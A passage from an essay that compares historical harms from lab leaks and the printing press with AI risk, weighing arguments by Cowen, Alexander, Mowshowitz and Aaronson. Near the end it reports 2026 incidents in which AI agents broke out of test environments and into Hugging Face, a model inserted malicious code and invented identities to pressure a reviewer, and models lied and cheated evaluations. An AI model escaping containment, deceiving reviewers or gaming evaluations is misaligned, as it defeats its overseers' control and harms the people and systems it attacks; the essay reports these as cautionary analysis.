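| COVID-19 | At least 7 million | Still in dispute | American funding suspension after five years, ban after six |

The quick responses all came in cases where nobody had died. This is probably because people knew what the danger was in those cases, rather than because deaths make governments complacent. Berg and the flu researchers described their own experiments, and the CDC published its own mistakes. After the deadlier events, governments withheld information or the origin remained disputed.

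Concealment does harm beyond leaving the cause unknown. Soviet officials knew about the anthrax leak almost immediately, but secrecy kept everyone else from learning anything. If China had cooperated fully on COVID-19, the origin might still be uncertain, but critics could not have treated every gap in the evidence as a sign of a cover-up.

The field's small size also made it easier to pause research. At Asilomar and in 2012, the researchers who had to stop could agree to do so among themselves. In 2014 they didn't need to agree, because most of them depended on the same government for funding.

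AI developers have some of these advantages. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and records of what a model did could make the cause of an accident easier to find than the origin of a virus. But the company responsible would usually hold those records, and no single funder can stop the work by withholding grants. With only six cases, we also can't rule out that researchers and governments paused quickly because they had little to lose. Berg gave up a few months of experiments, and the 2014 pause may have affected only 18 projects. An AI company that stopped for a year could lose its customers to a rival.

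## Whether the printing press caused Europe's religious wars

In principle, investigators can trace a laboratory leak to one building and one day. The harm that people attribute to the printing press built up across a continent over more than a century, so its cause is harder to establish. Writers who treat the press as a warning about AI usually assume this chain of events: printing made copies cheap, cheap copies let criticism of the Catholic Church spread quickly, the authorities tried and failed to censor it, the critics founded rival churches, and Catholics and Protestants went to war.

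The evidence linking printing to the spread of Protestantism is much better than the evidence linking it to the religious wars. Historians know where printers worked and which cities turned Protestant, and economists have compared the two, but nobody has made a similar comparison between printing and war.

### Cheap copies and quick reprints

The economists Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, collected data on printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600. In a summary for the London School of Economics, they report that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a hundred years after Gutenberg, which adds up to about 91% in a century. Adjusted for changes in the books' content and appearance, prices fell by 1.7% a year, or about 82% in a century.

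*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) estimates that printers had produced nearly 8 million books by 1500, while *What is an Incunabulum?* (Fourie) gives about 20 million. Even the lower figure may be more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years.

Luther's 30 publications between 1517 and 1520 sold over 300,000 copies. Moving books overland was expensive, and no copyright law stopped printers from copying one another, so his works spread mainly through reprinting. A traveller could bring one pamphlet to a town, and a local printer could make hundreds more. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages, which made it cheap and easy to hide. Most people couldn't read, but they could hear a pamphlet's arguments from a literate neighbour or a preacher.

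Luther called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace", and according to First Things' *The Typographical Reformation*, other Protestants of the time also saw it as a gift from God. They had a religious motive for saying so, but judging by the sales figures, printing does seem to have helped them.

Printing helped the Catholic Church too. The Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers, ordering prayer books, papal decrees and the indulgences that Luther attacked. Pettegree and Hall's *Reformation and the Book* finds that Luther's supporters dominated the German presses when he first became famous, but doubts that other countries followed the German pattern. This matters because some of the longest religious wars were in France and the Low Countries.

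### Why the bans failed

In 1515 Pope Leo X forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval (Tom Wheeler, *Gutenberg's message to the AI era*, Brookings, 2024). In 1517 printers in several cities were selling Luther's theses. Emperor Charles V banned all of Luther's writings in 1521, but this ban was little more effective.

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, consisted of hundreds of territories, and a ban worked only where the local ruler enforced it. The Catholic duke who ruled Leipzig enforced the ban on Luther's works. In 1524 the city's printers complained that they couldn't legally sell the works customers wanted and couldn't even give Catholic ones away. Printers in nearby territories took the business.

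In Spain and Italy, rulers and inquisitors usually worked together, and the book bans largely held. Venetian printers published more in the late 1400s than those of any other city, yet Venice stayed Catholic. Cologne, one of the largest printing centres in the German lands, also stayed Catholic. Censorship failed in much of the empire because political authority was divided, and printing increased the effects of that division.

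### Presses and Protestant cities

Simply comparing cities with and without a press can hide printing's effect on the Reformation, because printers didn't choose cities at random. They went where people bought books, which often meant a large city with a university or a bishop, and a bishop tended to keep his city Catholic. Rubin found that European cities with a press by 1500 were slightly less likely to turn Protestant than cities without one, although the difference could be due to chance.

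Rubin therefore compared cities that were similar in size, government, trade and religious institutions. He also allowed for their distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. With these adjustments, presses appeared to have helped the Reformation by 1560 and 1600, but not by 1530, when Luther's pamphlets should have mattered most.

Rubin suspected that unrecorded differences in literacy were hiding part of the effect. To get around this, he used each city's distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrument. Gutenberg's former assistants and partners kept the recipe for metal type to themselves for decades, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses first. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through its chance of having a press, he could use that distance to estimate the presses' effect.

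Suppose 60% of cities near Mainz had a press, compared with 40% of distant ones, and 35% of the near cities turned Protestant, compared with 25% of the distant ones. Dividing the 10-point difference in religion by the 20-point difference in presses implies that a press raised a city's chance of turning Protestant by 50 percentage points. Rubin's method is more elaborate but uses the same principle.

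| Increase in a city's chance of being Protestant if it had a press by 1500 | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing similar cities | No clear effect | 9.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Using distance from Mainz | 52.1 points | 43.6 points | 28.7 points |

The larger numbers depend on the assumption about Mainz. In the invented example, if being near Mainz made cities 4 points more Protestant for some reason other than presses, presses would explain only 6 of the 10 points, and their effect would be 30 points instead of 50. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops, governed themselves or grew quickly before the Reformation. These checks support the assumption, but he couldn't check for differences that nobody had recorded.

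A jump from no clear effect to 52 points is also suspiciously large. Rubin mentions in a footnote that another statistical method gave a negative estimate for 1600, though it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more. His work is good evidence that early presses helped the Reformation, but weak evidence of how much they helped.

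In his own figures, the effect of an early press had shrunk by almost half by 1600, eighteen years before the Thirty Years' War began. He thinks politics, the spread of printing to more cities and the Catholic Church's response had become more important by then.

Dittmar and Seabold also asked whether competition among printers mattered. A city's only printer often depended on orders from the city council and had little reason to risk them by printing Luther, whom councils usually opposed at first. Printers with rivals needed something new to sell, and in Strasbourg even a committed Catholic printer published Protestant works.

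Busy, open-minded cities might have attracted both more printers and more Protestants, so Dittmar and Seabold looked at the effects of printers' deaths in the years just before 1517. A master printer's death often broke up agreements between local firms and let newcomers in. Printers did not die because their cities were about to turn Protestant, so the deaths changed competition more or less at random. Cities with more printers would also have more deaths, so the two economists adjusted for the number of firms each city had earlier.

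Cities with more competition produced more Protestant works and were more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation. *Media, markets and institutional change*, an earlier paper from the same project, found that competition mattered most where city governments were least independent of feudal lords. Many of the new laws also set up public schools and help for the poor, so the best evidence of how Protestant printing affected cities concerns changes that most people would now welcome.

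### A manual for hunting witches

Witch trials connect printed books to deaths more directly. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a friar and inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook that described witches as part of a conspiracy with the devil. He urged judges to prosecute them and explained how, including by torture. Courts in Europe tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about 45,000 of them. People had believed in witches for centuries, but such large hunts were new.

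A team of sociologists compared the dates of the first witch trials in 553 central European cities with the publication dates of 28 editions of Kramer's book, allowing for religious battles, bad weather, local government and trade routes. A city's odds of holding its first trial were 30% higher when printers had issued about 1.7 more editions than average in the previous ten years. Cities were also more likely to hold a first trial if their neighbours had held trials.

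The figure for editions is less convincing than the one for neighbours. In any year, the number of recent editions was the same for every city, so anything else that changed across the region at the same time could have produced the pattern. Being close to a city where printers published the book made no difference. The researchers suggest that books travelled too easily for distance to matter, which is plausible but means that the distance result can't count as evidence for their explanation.

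Printers might also have published the book because people already wanted trials. The researchers point out that only five of the nine cities where printers published it held any trials, so local demand probably doesn't explain where they published it. Court records are more persuasive than the statistics. Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489 when deciding on charges against local people, and officials in Trier used it to justify trials in the early 1580s.

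A printed manual gave judges reasons and methods for prosecuting witches that had previously been known only to a small circle of churchmen. Printing did not create the fear of witches, and judges still had to order the executions, but many of them thought they were protecting their towns.

### From rival churches to war

The first large war between Catholic and Protestant states in the German lands began in 1546, nearly thirty years after Luther's theses. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. The Holy Roman Empire then went more than sixty years without another general religious war, although it had more presses than ever.

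The German Peasants' War of 1524–26 came much sooner. Rebels published the Twelve Articles, a list of demands that used the Bible to argue against serfdom, and printers produced perhaps 25,000 copies in two months. The lords crushed the revolt and may have killed as many as 100,000 people. Printing clearly helped spread the rebels' demands, but peasants had revolted over rents and serfdom long before the printing press, and Luther condemned the rebels.

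Princes had their own reasons to support the Reformation, because those who broke with Rome could take over monasteries and their land. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) documents a "massive reallocation of resources" from religious to secular purposes. A prince who had taken monastic land had good reason to fight for it, whether or not he had read any printed pamphlets.

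Alliances often crossed religious lines. In the war of 1546, the Protestant duke Maurice of Saxony fought for the Catholic emperor, who rewarded him with his cousin's title and much of his cousin's land. During the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the emperor, then joined the war itself to weaken the Habsburgs, the Catholic dynasty that ruled both Austria and Spain. The French wars of religion began soon after King Henry II died, leaving his young sons on the throne and powerful noble families competing to control them. The Dutch revolted against Spanish taxes and rule as well as religious persecution.

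Religion was a real motive for the wars as well as an excuse. The nobles who started the Bohemian revolt in 1618 were defending Protestant rights that they thought their Habsburg king was taking away. Religion also gave rulers allies abroad who shared their faith, and it made compromise harder.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a cause's effect can shrink over several steps. Suppose printing raised the chance that large Protestant churches would survive from 30% to 80%. Suppose also that the chance of a war on the scale of the Thirty Years' War was 90% with such churches and 50% without them, because dynasties had other reasons to fight. Printing would then have raised the chance of such a war from 62% to 82%, an increase of 20 percentage points, compared with 50 points for the churches' survival.

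- With printing, the chance of war is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%.
- Without printing, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%.

By these guesses, printing raised the churches' chance of survival by 50 percentage points but the chance of war by only 20, about a quarter of the total risk of war. Different guesses would change that share, but anyone who uses the war's death toll to measure the harm done by printing assumes it was close to 100%.

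Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, called digital technology "an accelerant" in Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019). The word also suits printing, which could make religious conflict spread faster, but only where tensions already existed and something set them off.

### War without presses, presses without war

Printing was neither sufficient nor necessary to cause religious wars, since some places with presses had none and some places without presses did.

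| Place | Printing | Conflict over religion |
|---|---|---|
| Bohemia, 1419–34 | None | A reform movement fought off several crusades |
| Ottoman and Persian empires, 1500s | Almost none in Arabic script | Repeated wars, partly between Sunni and Shia rulers |
| Italy, 1500s | Some of Europe's busiest presses | No general war between Catholics and Protestants |
| Korea, from the 1200s | Metal movable type | No comparable war |
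| China, from the 700s | Woodblocks, and some movable type from the 1040s | Revolts by religious sects, but no split like the Reformation |

The followers of Jan Hus in Bohemia made several of the same complaints as Luther, a century before him. After a Church council had Hus burned in 1415, they won a war and a degree of toleration without the printing press. But their movement stayed mostly in and around Bohemia, whereas Luther's spread across northern Europe. Printing may therefore have affected how many countries a religious war reached more than whether one happened.

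Bi Sheng, a Chinese artisan, made movable type from baked clay about four centuries before Gutenberg. Most Chinese printers still preferred to carve each page into a wooden block. Chinese has thousands of characters, so a printer needed an enormous stock of type, while blocks were cheap to carve and could be stored for reprinting. By the late 1500s Chinese publishers were selling inexpensive books in large numbers, so a lack of cheap print can't explain why China had no Reformation.

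Koreans were casting metal type by the 1200s, and the oldest surviving book printed with it dates from 1377. The royal court controlled much of the printing and often produced only small editions for officials and scholars. Most of these books were in Chinese characters, which few Koreans could read. King Sejong introduced a simple alphabet in the 1440s, but the educated elite kept using Chinese for serious work.

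East Asia's political and religious setting also differed from Europe's. No single church there claimed the kind of authority over belief that the pope did, so there was less religious unity for pamphlets to break. A Chinese author in trouble couldn't move to a rival state a day's ride away. Ambitious men also studied the same classics for the civil service examinations. Any of these differences might explain the different outcome, and with so few cases nobody can tell which mattered most.

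China did eventually have a huge war in which a printed religious text played a part. In the 1830s Hong Xiuquan, who kept failing the examinations, received a Christian tract from a missionary. He later decided that he was the younger brother of Jesus and led the Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864. By then China had been printing for more than a thousand years. The tract was important to Hong, but he was able to raise an army because of famine, poverty and a weak government.

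### Whether the press or its users made the difference

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that historians had badly underrated printing. Scribes introduced new errors with every copy, while printers could give readers in different cities nearly identical texts, so scholars could compare the same page, correct mistakes and build on one another's work. Printing also preserved ideas, because the authorities could no longer destroy a heresy by burning a few manuscripts. Eisenstein thought printing had changed what a religious protest could achieve, though she didn't think it was the only cause of the Reformation.

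Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often unreliable. Printers made mistakes, pirated one another's books and put false names on title pages, and unauthorised editions of Luther's works were widespread. He argued that readers came to trust print only because booksellers, guilds, licensing officials and learned societies spent a long time making it trustworthy. Eisenstein's *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* (2002) and Johns's *How to Acknowledge a Revolution* (2002) continued the argument in the same issue of the *American Historical Review*.

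The East Asian record better fits Johns's view that printing's effects depend on what people build around the technology, and so vary between societies, than the view that they come from the technology itself. But his objection does little to weaken the link between printing and the Reformation, because a pirated pamphlet full of mistakes could spread Luther's ideas about as well as an authorised one. Rubin similarly connects the press to the Reformation through the speed of copying.

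Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin also doubted the link, although they thought printing was enormously important. In 1958 they dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that it had produced the Reformation. Rubin's results are a reasonable answer to them if the claim is that printing helped, but they don't show that it was enough by itself.

Drimmer (2025), an art historian who also studies books, criticizes an optimistic version of the analogy in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*. She objects to promoters of AI using the slogan in her title as proof that AI will benefit everyone. She writes that printing depended on paper, roads and people who could already read, and that people in Asia had been printing from woodblocks since the 8th century. She also argues that letting more people buy something does not give them political power, and that much of what printers sold was nonsense.

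She is right about the slogan. Her point that a press needs paper and readers is weaker, since a match also needs oxygen to start a fire and still makes a difference. But the pessimists' claim that "the printing press caused the wars of religion" is just as short as the slogan and leaves out just as much.

### What carries over to AI

Printing shows that a technology can contribute to terrible harm without an accident or a villain. Printers wanted to sell books, Luther wanted to save souls, and many of the judges in witch trials wanted to protect their neighbours. The harm came through existing courts, churches and armies. An AI system that millions of people use for advice could similarly change their beliefs and how their institutions behave, while working exactly as its developers intended.

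Benefits and harms also came from the same presses. The pamphlets that divided Christians helped create public schools, and printers who published astronomy also published guides to torture. Nobody could have kept the benefits and prevented the harms just by controlling who owned a press.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the case to argue that cheaper information does not by itself spread the truth. He contrasts the success of Kramer's handbook with the slow sales of Copernicus's book on the movements of the planets. The contrast is a little unfair, since Copernicus wrote for mathematicians. Religion News Service has published a similar comparison between witch-hunting manuals and false information online.

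Harari also sees an important limit to the analogy. A press can't write a pamphlet or decide who gets it, so people had to write and distribute every harmful book. AI systems can already write, choose and act with little supervision, so we can't use the worst harm in printing's history to judge how bad a loss of control over AI could be.

AI is also spreading much faster than printing did. Aside from the Peasants' War, the major religious wars came decades after Luther's theses, so rulers had time to try solutions, see them fail and try again. The settlement of 1555 left out Calvinists, a growing Protestant group, which helped cause the war that began in 1618. With AI, governments might have to correct such mistakes in years instead of generations.

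Wheeler concludes from the history of printing that governments should oversee AI's effects. He thinks they can't control the technology itself, because so many people can copy and change openly released models. His Brookings article gives Leo X's ban as an early, "ham-handed" example of overseeing effects, since the pope targeted books because he couldn't control presses. But the ban failed in much of Europe because rulers didn't cooperate, and overseeing AI's effects would require governments to cooperate too. The most capable AI models are also harder to make than a printing press, and only a few companies can afford to train them.

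Overseeing a technology's effects works best when harm is visible early and people can still undo it. Fraud and discrimination, two of Wheeler's examples, plausibly meet those conditions. Oversight would have been much harder during the Reformation, when the authorities disagreed about whether the effects were harmful. It would come too late for an AI system that had permanently escaped human control.

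## The argument that nobody could have foreseen printing's effects

Europe's rulers handled the effects of printing badly, and one excuse for them is that nobody in 1450 could have known what was coming. The economist Tyler Cowen has turned that excuse into an argument for going ahead with AI. Cowen (2023) published it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in the same month that OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. It runs roughly like this:

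1. Printing brought great good, including the scientific and industrial revolutions, and great harm, perhaps including the wars of religion. The good was much greater.
2. Nobody at the start could have predicted either.
3. AI is a change of the same order, so nobody can predict its longer-term effects.
4. Every detailed scenario for AI, including human extinction, is therefore unlikely and deserves little weight.
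5. The calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it.
6. Society should go ahead.

Cowen thinks that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, but that "the absolute quantity of the bad disruptions will be high". He supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it. But he distrusts long chains of reasoning that end in doom, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society holds together, so people who keep imagining the future tend to get gloomier. He recommends "radical agnosticism" instead.

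Cowen doesn't quite follow his own argument. He expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms, which is a long-term forecast of the kind he says nobody can make.

### Whether uncertainty means safety

Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

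Alexander tried to work out what else Cowen could mean. Cowen might mean that inventions almost never kill everybody, but that depends on treating AI as one more invention, and people can choose other reference classes. Or he might mean that extinction is only one of very many possible outcomes, but the probability this gives extinction depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. The table shows what happens if a forecaster treats every outcome on a list as equally likely.

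| The forecaster's list | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 100 outcomes, one of which is extinction | 1% |
| 200 outcomes, one of which is extinction | 0.5% |
| 99 harmless outcomes and 25 different ways for AI to kill everyone | 20% |
| Extinction or no extinction | 50% |

The forecaster knows the same amount about AI in every row. Cowen may also be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but the total risk of extinction could still be high. If there were 100 equally likely futures and 33 ended in extinction, each future would have a 1% chance, but the chance of extinction would be 33%, which was Alexander's own estimate at the time.

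Alexander adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same weakness as the lists, because a forecaster who distinguishes between AI killing everyone, killing some people and killing nobody would start at 33% for each. He argues more convincingly that "distant possibility", Cowen's phrase for extinction, could mean 1% or 10%, and that anyone with a number in mind needs reasons for it.

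Perhaps Cowen thinks that the worriers have the burden of proof. In May 2023 he told the podcast host Russ Roberts that they needed to make a more convincing case (*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, 2023). That is reasonable, and weak arguments for doom shouldn't change anyone's mind much. But it doesn't settle what people should believe before they hear the arguments. Alexander recalls experts saying early in the COVID-19 outbreak that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

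### Forecasts that survive without the details

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with Cowen about nearly every earlier invention and welcomed the AI models of 2023, but he disagrees about machines more intelligent than people. He argues that some forecasts hold across many different futures. Nobody who saw the first campfires could have predicted the steam engine, but a shrewd observer might have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals and destroy much of what those animals needed. Mowshowitz thinks that if people build machines that pursue goals, can copy themselves, and are smarter and faster than humans, the machines will by default take control, whatever the details.

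Mowshowitz also argues that agnosticism counts against Cowen's position. Most of the ways matter could be arranged contain nothing that people value, so someone who had no idea what a powerful AI would do with the world should expect to dislike the result. This argument treats the AI's goals as almost random, but developers train models on human writing and select for helpful behaviour, however imperfectly. Mowshowitz's case requires fewer details than Cowen implies, but it still depends on his premises about what the machines will be able to do and what they will want.

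One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that engineers can identify a reactor design that might melt down, even though it is hard to predict how a technology will change society over the long run. They could have warned about the reactor at Three Mile Island without foreseeing the politics of nuclear power. Whether developers can keep control of an AI system is also partly an engineering question, and researchers can already test parts of it. Cowen's argument is much stronger against forecasts of how voters, employers and governments will respond to AI. His doubts still apply in part to many extinction scenarios, because the damage from a malfunction depends on how people respond to it.

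### What people did foresee about print

Scholars also noticed a technical flaw in printing almost at once: a printer's mistake spoiled hundreds of copies, where a scribe's spoiled only one. According to History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*, the scholar and archbishop Niccolò Perotti first welcomed printing as a great gift, but by 1471 he was attacking the careless editing of books printed in Rome and asking for central supervision. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* describes an example of the problem from that year. A printer in Bologna published a wildly inaccurate edition of Ovid, which readers treasured because it was the first in print, while a far better edition published in Rome a few months later was forgotten.

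Other critics predicted how printing would affect society. In 1473 or 1474 Filippo de Strata, a scribe in a religious house on the Venetian island of Murano, asked the doge, Venice's head of state, to ban printing. Some of his reasons were self-interested, since printers were taking work from scribes, and some were prudish. But he also predicted that ordinary people who read the Bible in crude Italian translations would interpret it for themselves and stray from the Church's teaching.

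Officials soon had similar worries. In 1478 the leaders of Cologne sued to stop the sale of a printed book that challenged their authority. *The First Call for Press Censorship* (2018) describes the case as "the first censorship trial on record". In 1485 Berthold of Henneberg, archbishop of Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, issued an edict that Kawohl quotes in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*. Berthold called printing a "divine art", but complained that greedy or vain men were using it to translate religious books into German for the common people. He asked how "ignorant and unlearned men and women" could identify the true meaning of scripture. Anyone who sold such translations without a censor's approval faced excommunication, a fine and the loss of the books. Pope Alexander VI, who extended censorship in 1501, also thought printing was useful but capable of "serious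 evils", according to History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship*.

So Cowen is wrong that nobody had any real idea what printing would do. Thirty-two years before Luther's theses, the archbishop of Mainz correctly expected cheap religious books to spread heresy. Some of the optimists were less accurate. The friar Bernardino da Feltre believed that God had shed so much light through print that people no longer had an excuse for sin. The bishop of Würzburg hired printers in 1479 mainly to standardize his diocese's prayer books, and within fifty years printers were helping to divide the Church.

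The critics correctly predicted that printing would cause trouble for the Church, but they got most of the details wrong. They worried about uneducated readers, but Martin Luther, who split the Church, was a professor of theology. The peasants who used the Bible to argue against serfdom in 1525 were closer to what Berthold had feared. As far as anyone knows, neither he nor de Strata predicted rival state churches or a thirty-year war, and they certainly didn't predict modern science. Their correct prediction also took little imagination, because the Church had already fought the followers of Jan Hus in Bohemia, and printing made that kind of trouble easier to cause.

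Cowen could fairly answer that we remember Berthold because he turned out to be right. People in the 1480s heard many complaints about printing and had no good way to tell which ones would matter in 1525. Even if they had correctly predicted heresy, they could not have judged from that alone whether printing was worth having.

### If the critics had won

The doge ignored de Strata. Venice left its printers almost uncontrolled until 1515, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. By 1500, nearly 150 Venetian presses had issued more than 4,000 editions, about one in seven of those published in Europe. If the doge had agreed to a ban, the printers would probably have moved to another city, as the trade in Luther's works later moved out of Leipzig. Venice would have lost an industry, but the ban would have had little effect on most of Europe's readers.

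A lasting ban across the whole continent might have kept the Reformation smaller, but it would also have kept books expensive and slowed the work of scholars. Nobody can measure that loss. The Ottoman Empire, where Muslims printed almost nothing in Arabic script before the 1720s, is the closest test, but it differed from western Europe in too many other ways to settle the question.

A reader of Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, raised a similar difficulty about pausing AI. When one region blocks a technology, people can see what it is missing by looking at its neighbours, but a worldwide pause would leave no neighbours for comparison.

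Berthold, unlike de Strata, wanted to license books and keep the presses. Spain and Italy adopted something like his policy. They escaped a general religious war at home, but inquisitors decided what people could read. Most modern readers would think that a bad trade-off, but it shows that Europe had options between banning the press and letting printers do as they liked. Cowen's advice to "take the plunge" with AI leaves out the equivalent options today.

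### Aaronson's question

In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in building more powerful AI models. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist working on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI that year, asked the signatories whether their reasons would have applied to "basically any nascent technology", and listed the printing press first. If the only reasons for a pause are that nobody knows the consequences and that bad people will misuse the invention, the same reasons would have justified stopping Gutenberg.

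The signatories could say that AI is different because it could one day be to humans what humans are to orangutans. Aaronson thought this answer was consistent and associated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI will kill everyone. It is also the most important objection for Cowen to answer, because nobody feared that printing presses would outwit people.

They could instead accept the conclusion and say that Europe should have paused the press to avoid the religious wars. They would then have to trust the governments of the time, which burned heretics, to run the pause. One of Aaronson's readers, Alexis Hunt, proposed a compromise in which people pause only for dangers they can already name, with a limit of about 18 months for writing rules. This is more sensible, but it would still have allowed Berthold to hold back German Bibles for a year and a half, because he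 could name the danger he feared.

Aaronson was undecided in 2023. He thought advanced AI might eventually need the kind of safeguards that nuclear weapons have. But he could as easily imagine a new model saving the world as ending it, and he didn't see why the second outcome was a thousand times more likely. He said that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause.

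Aaronson has since moved towards caution, for a different reason. In 2025 he read a draft of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his response, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he was now convinced governments needed to be more careful, and wished he had got there sooner. He pointed out that AI models had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had predicted, and that companies were racing one another and dropping promises about safety. He remained less sure of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, and doubted that an AI could cover the Earth in self-copying machines within days. He favoured more safety research and rules on safety and transparency, but didn't ask for a pause in that piece. Aaronson (2026) praised a film by Daniel Roher for its message that this is a time of promise and peril "much like the early nuclear age".

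The behaviour of actual systems, which researchers can check, did much to persuade him. A radical agnostic could change his mind on the same evidence without claiming to know what society will look like in fifty years.

### Old panics and new ones

A cruder version of Cowen's argument, without the uncertainty, is that people always panic about new things and are always wrong. Yann LeCun, for instance, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee.

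Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the case more carefully. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next great war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. People later expected fallout, overpopulation, pollution or global warming to end civilisation. The article accepts that each prediction needs its own assessment, but argues that the series as a whole reflects an appetite for technological doom that has little to do with the evidence. It finds no such popular fear during the Industrial Revolution and dates the habit to the years after the First World War. This rather undermines the idea that people have always panicked.

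Some of the article's examples support the people who worried. Baldwin correctly predicted that bombers would wreck cities, though he was wrong about civilisation. The article says that rich countries solved most of their pollution problems after governments required factories to install better equipment. If warnings helped bring about those rules, people's predictions of disaster helped prevent it.

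Alexander took up the coffee comparison on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that past false alarms would discredit a new alarm only if they were more common than real dangers that people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and nobody has counted. Kings who feared that coffee houses would breed revolution weren't wrong, either. He admitted that his own side uses the same trick when it cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power.

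At most, a record of false alarms makes alarm uninformative. Suppose 5% of new technologies are deadly, and people panic about 90% of both the deadly and the harmless ones. Then 5% of the technologies they panic about will be deadly, the same share as among all new technologies, so their panic isn't evidence of either danger or safety.

Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky himself once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Alexander imagines someone who warns a friend against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. Each dose does no harm, so the friend laughs at the next warning, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The story is fair to people who say each time that this dose might be fatal, but less fair to the sceptics, because it assumes that a fatal dose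 exists, which they doubt. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction, unlike the warnings in the story, gave a date and was wrong.

Critics can also be right about an invention's harms but wrong to oppose it. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, points out that looms did put textile workers out of work and books did make people worse at memorising poems, but says the benefits were worth it. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that critics such as de Strata and the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, usually lose because far more people gain from cheap books and cloth than lose their trade. That reasoning is a good way to predict who will win the argument over AI, but a poor way to judge whether the losing side will be right.

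### Caution, boldness or neither

Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the old stability is ending with or without AI. Mowshowitz replied that if everyone must fly eventually, that is a reason to work on the plane first.

Neither answer follows from uncertainty alone. Mowshowitz offers figures, which he doesn't endorse, of a 50% chance that everyone dies if the United States builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it instead. Someone who believed them and saw no other choice would tell the Americans to hurry. But if a treaty could hold both countries back until researchers had cut the risk to 10%, the same person would want the treaty. The choice depends on predictions about whether China would keep going, whether a treaty would hold and whether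 researchers would learn anything useful in the meantime.

The case for caution is stronger if some mistakes with AI would be permanent, since people can end a pause but can't undo extinction. Cowen is probably right that anyone replaying history would "take the printing press in a heartbeat", but Europe survived its mistakes with printing and had centuries to enjoy the benefits. Still, the permanence of extinction isn't enough to justify a delay. The risk also has to be large enough to matter, and the delay has to reduce it. Otherwise the same reasoning would forbid every invention that somebody can imagine causing a fatal accident, and Aaronson's question about the printing press would have no good answer.

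## AI incidents as warnings

Anyone deciding how cautious to be about AI can now look at incidents as well as the many forecasts. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", Cyber Daily reported. No AI disaster has yet demonstrated the danger, and it is unclear how serious a warning the smaller incidents of 2026 are.

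The historian Garton Ash (2026) notes in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke out of test environments within a few months. He adds that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model online, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a human reviewer. The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of these incidents.

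### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a long task on its own, received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see everything they could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

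Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

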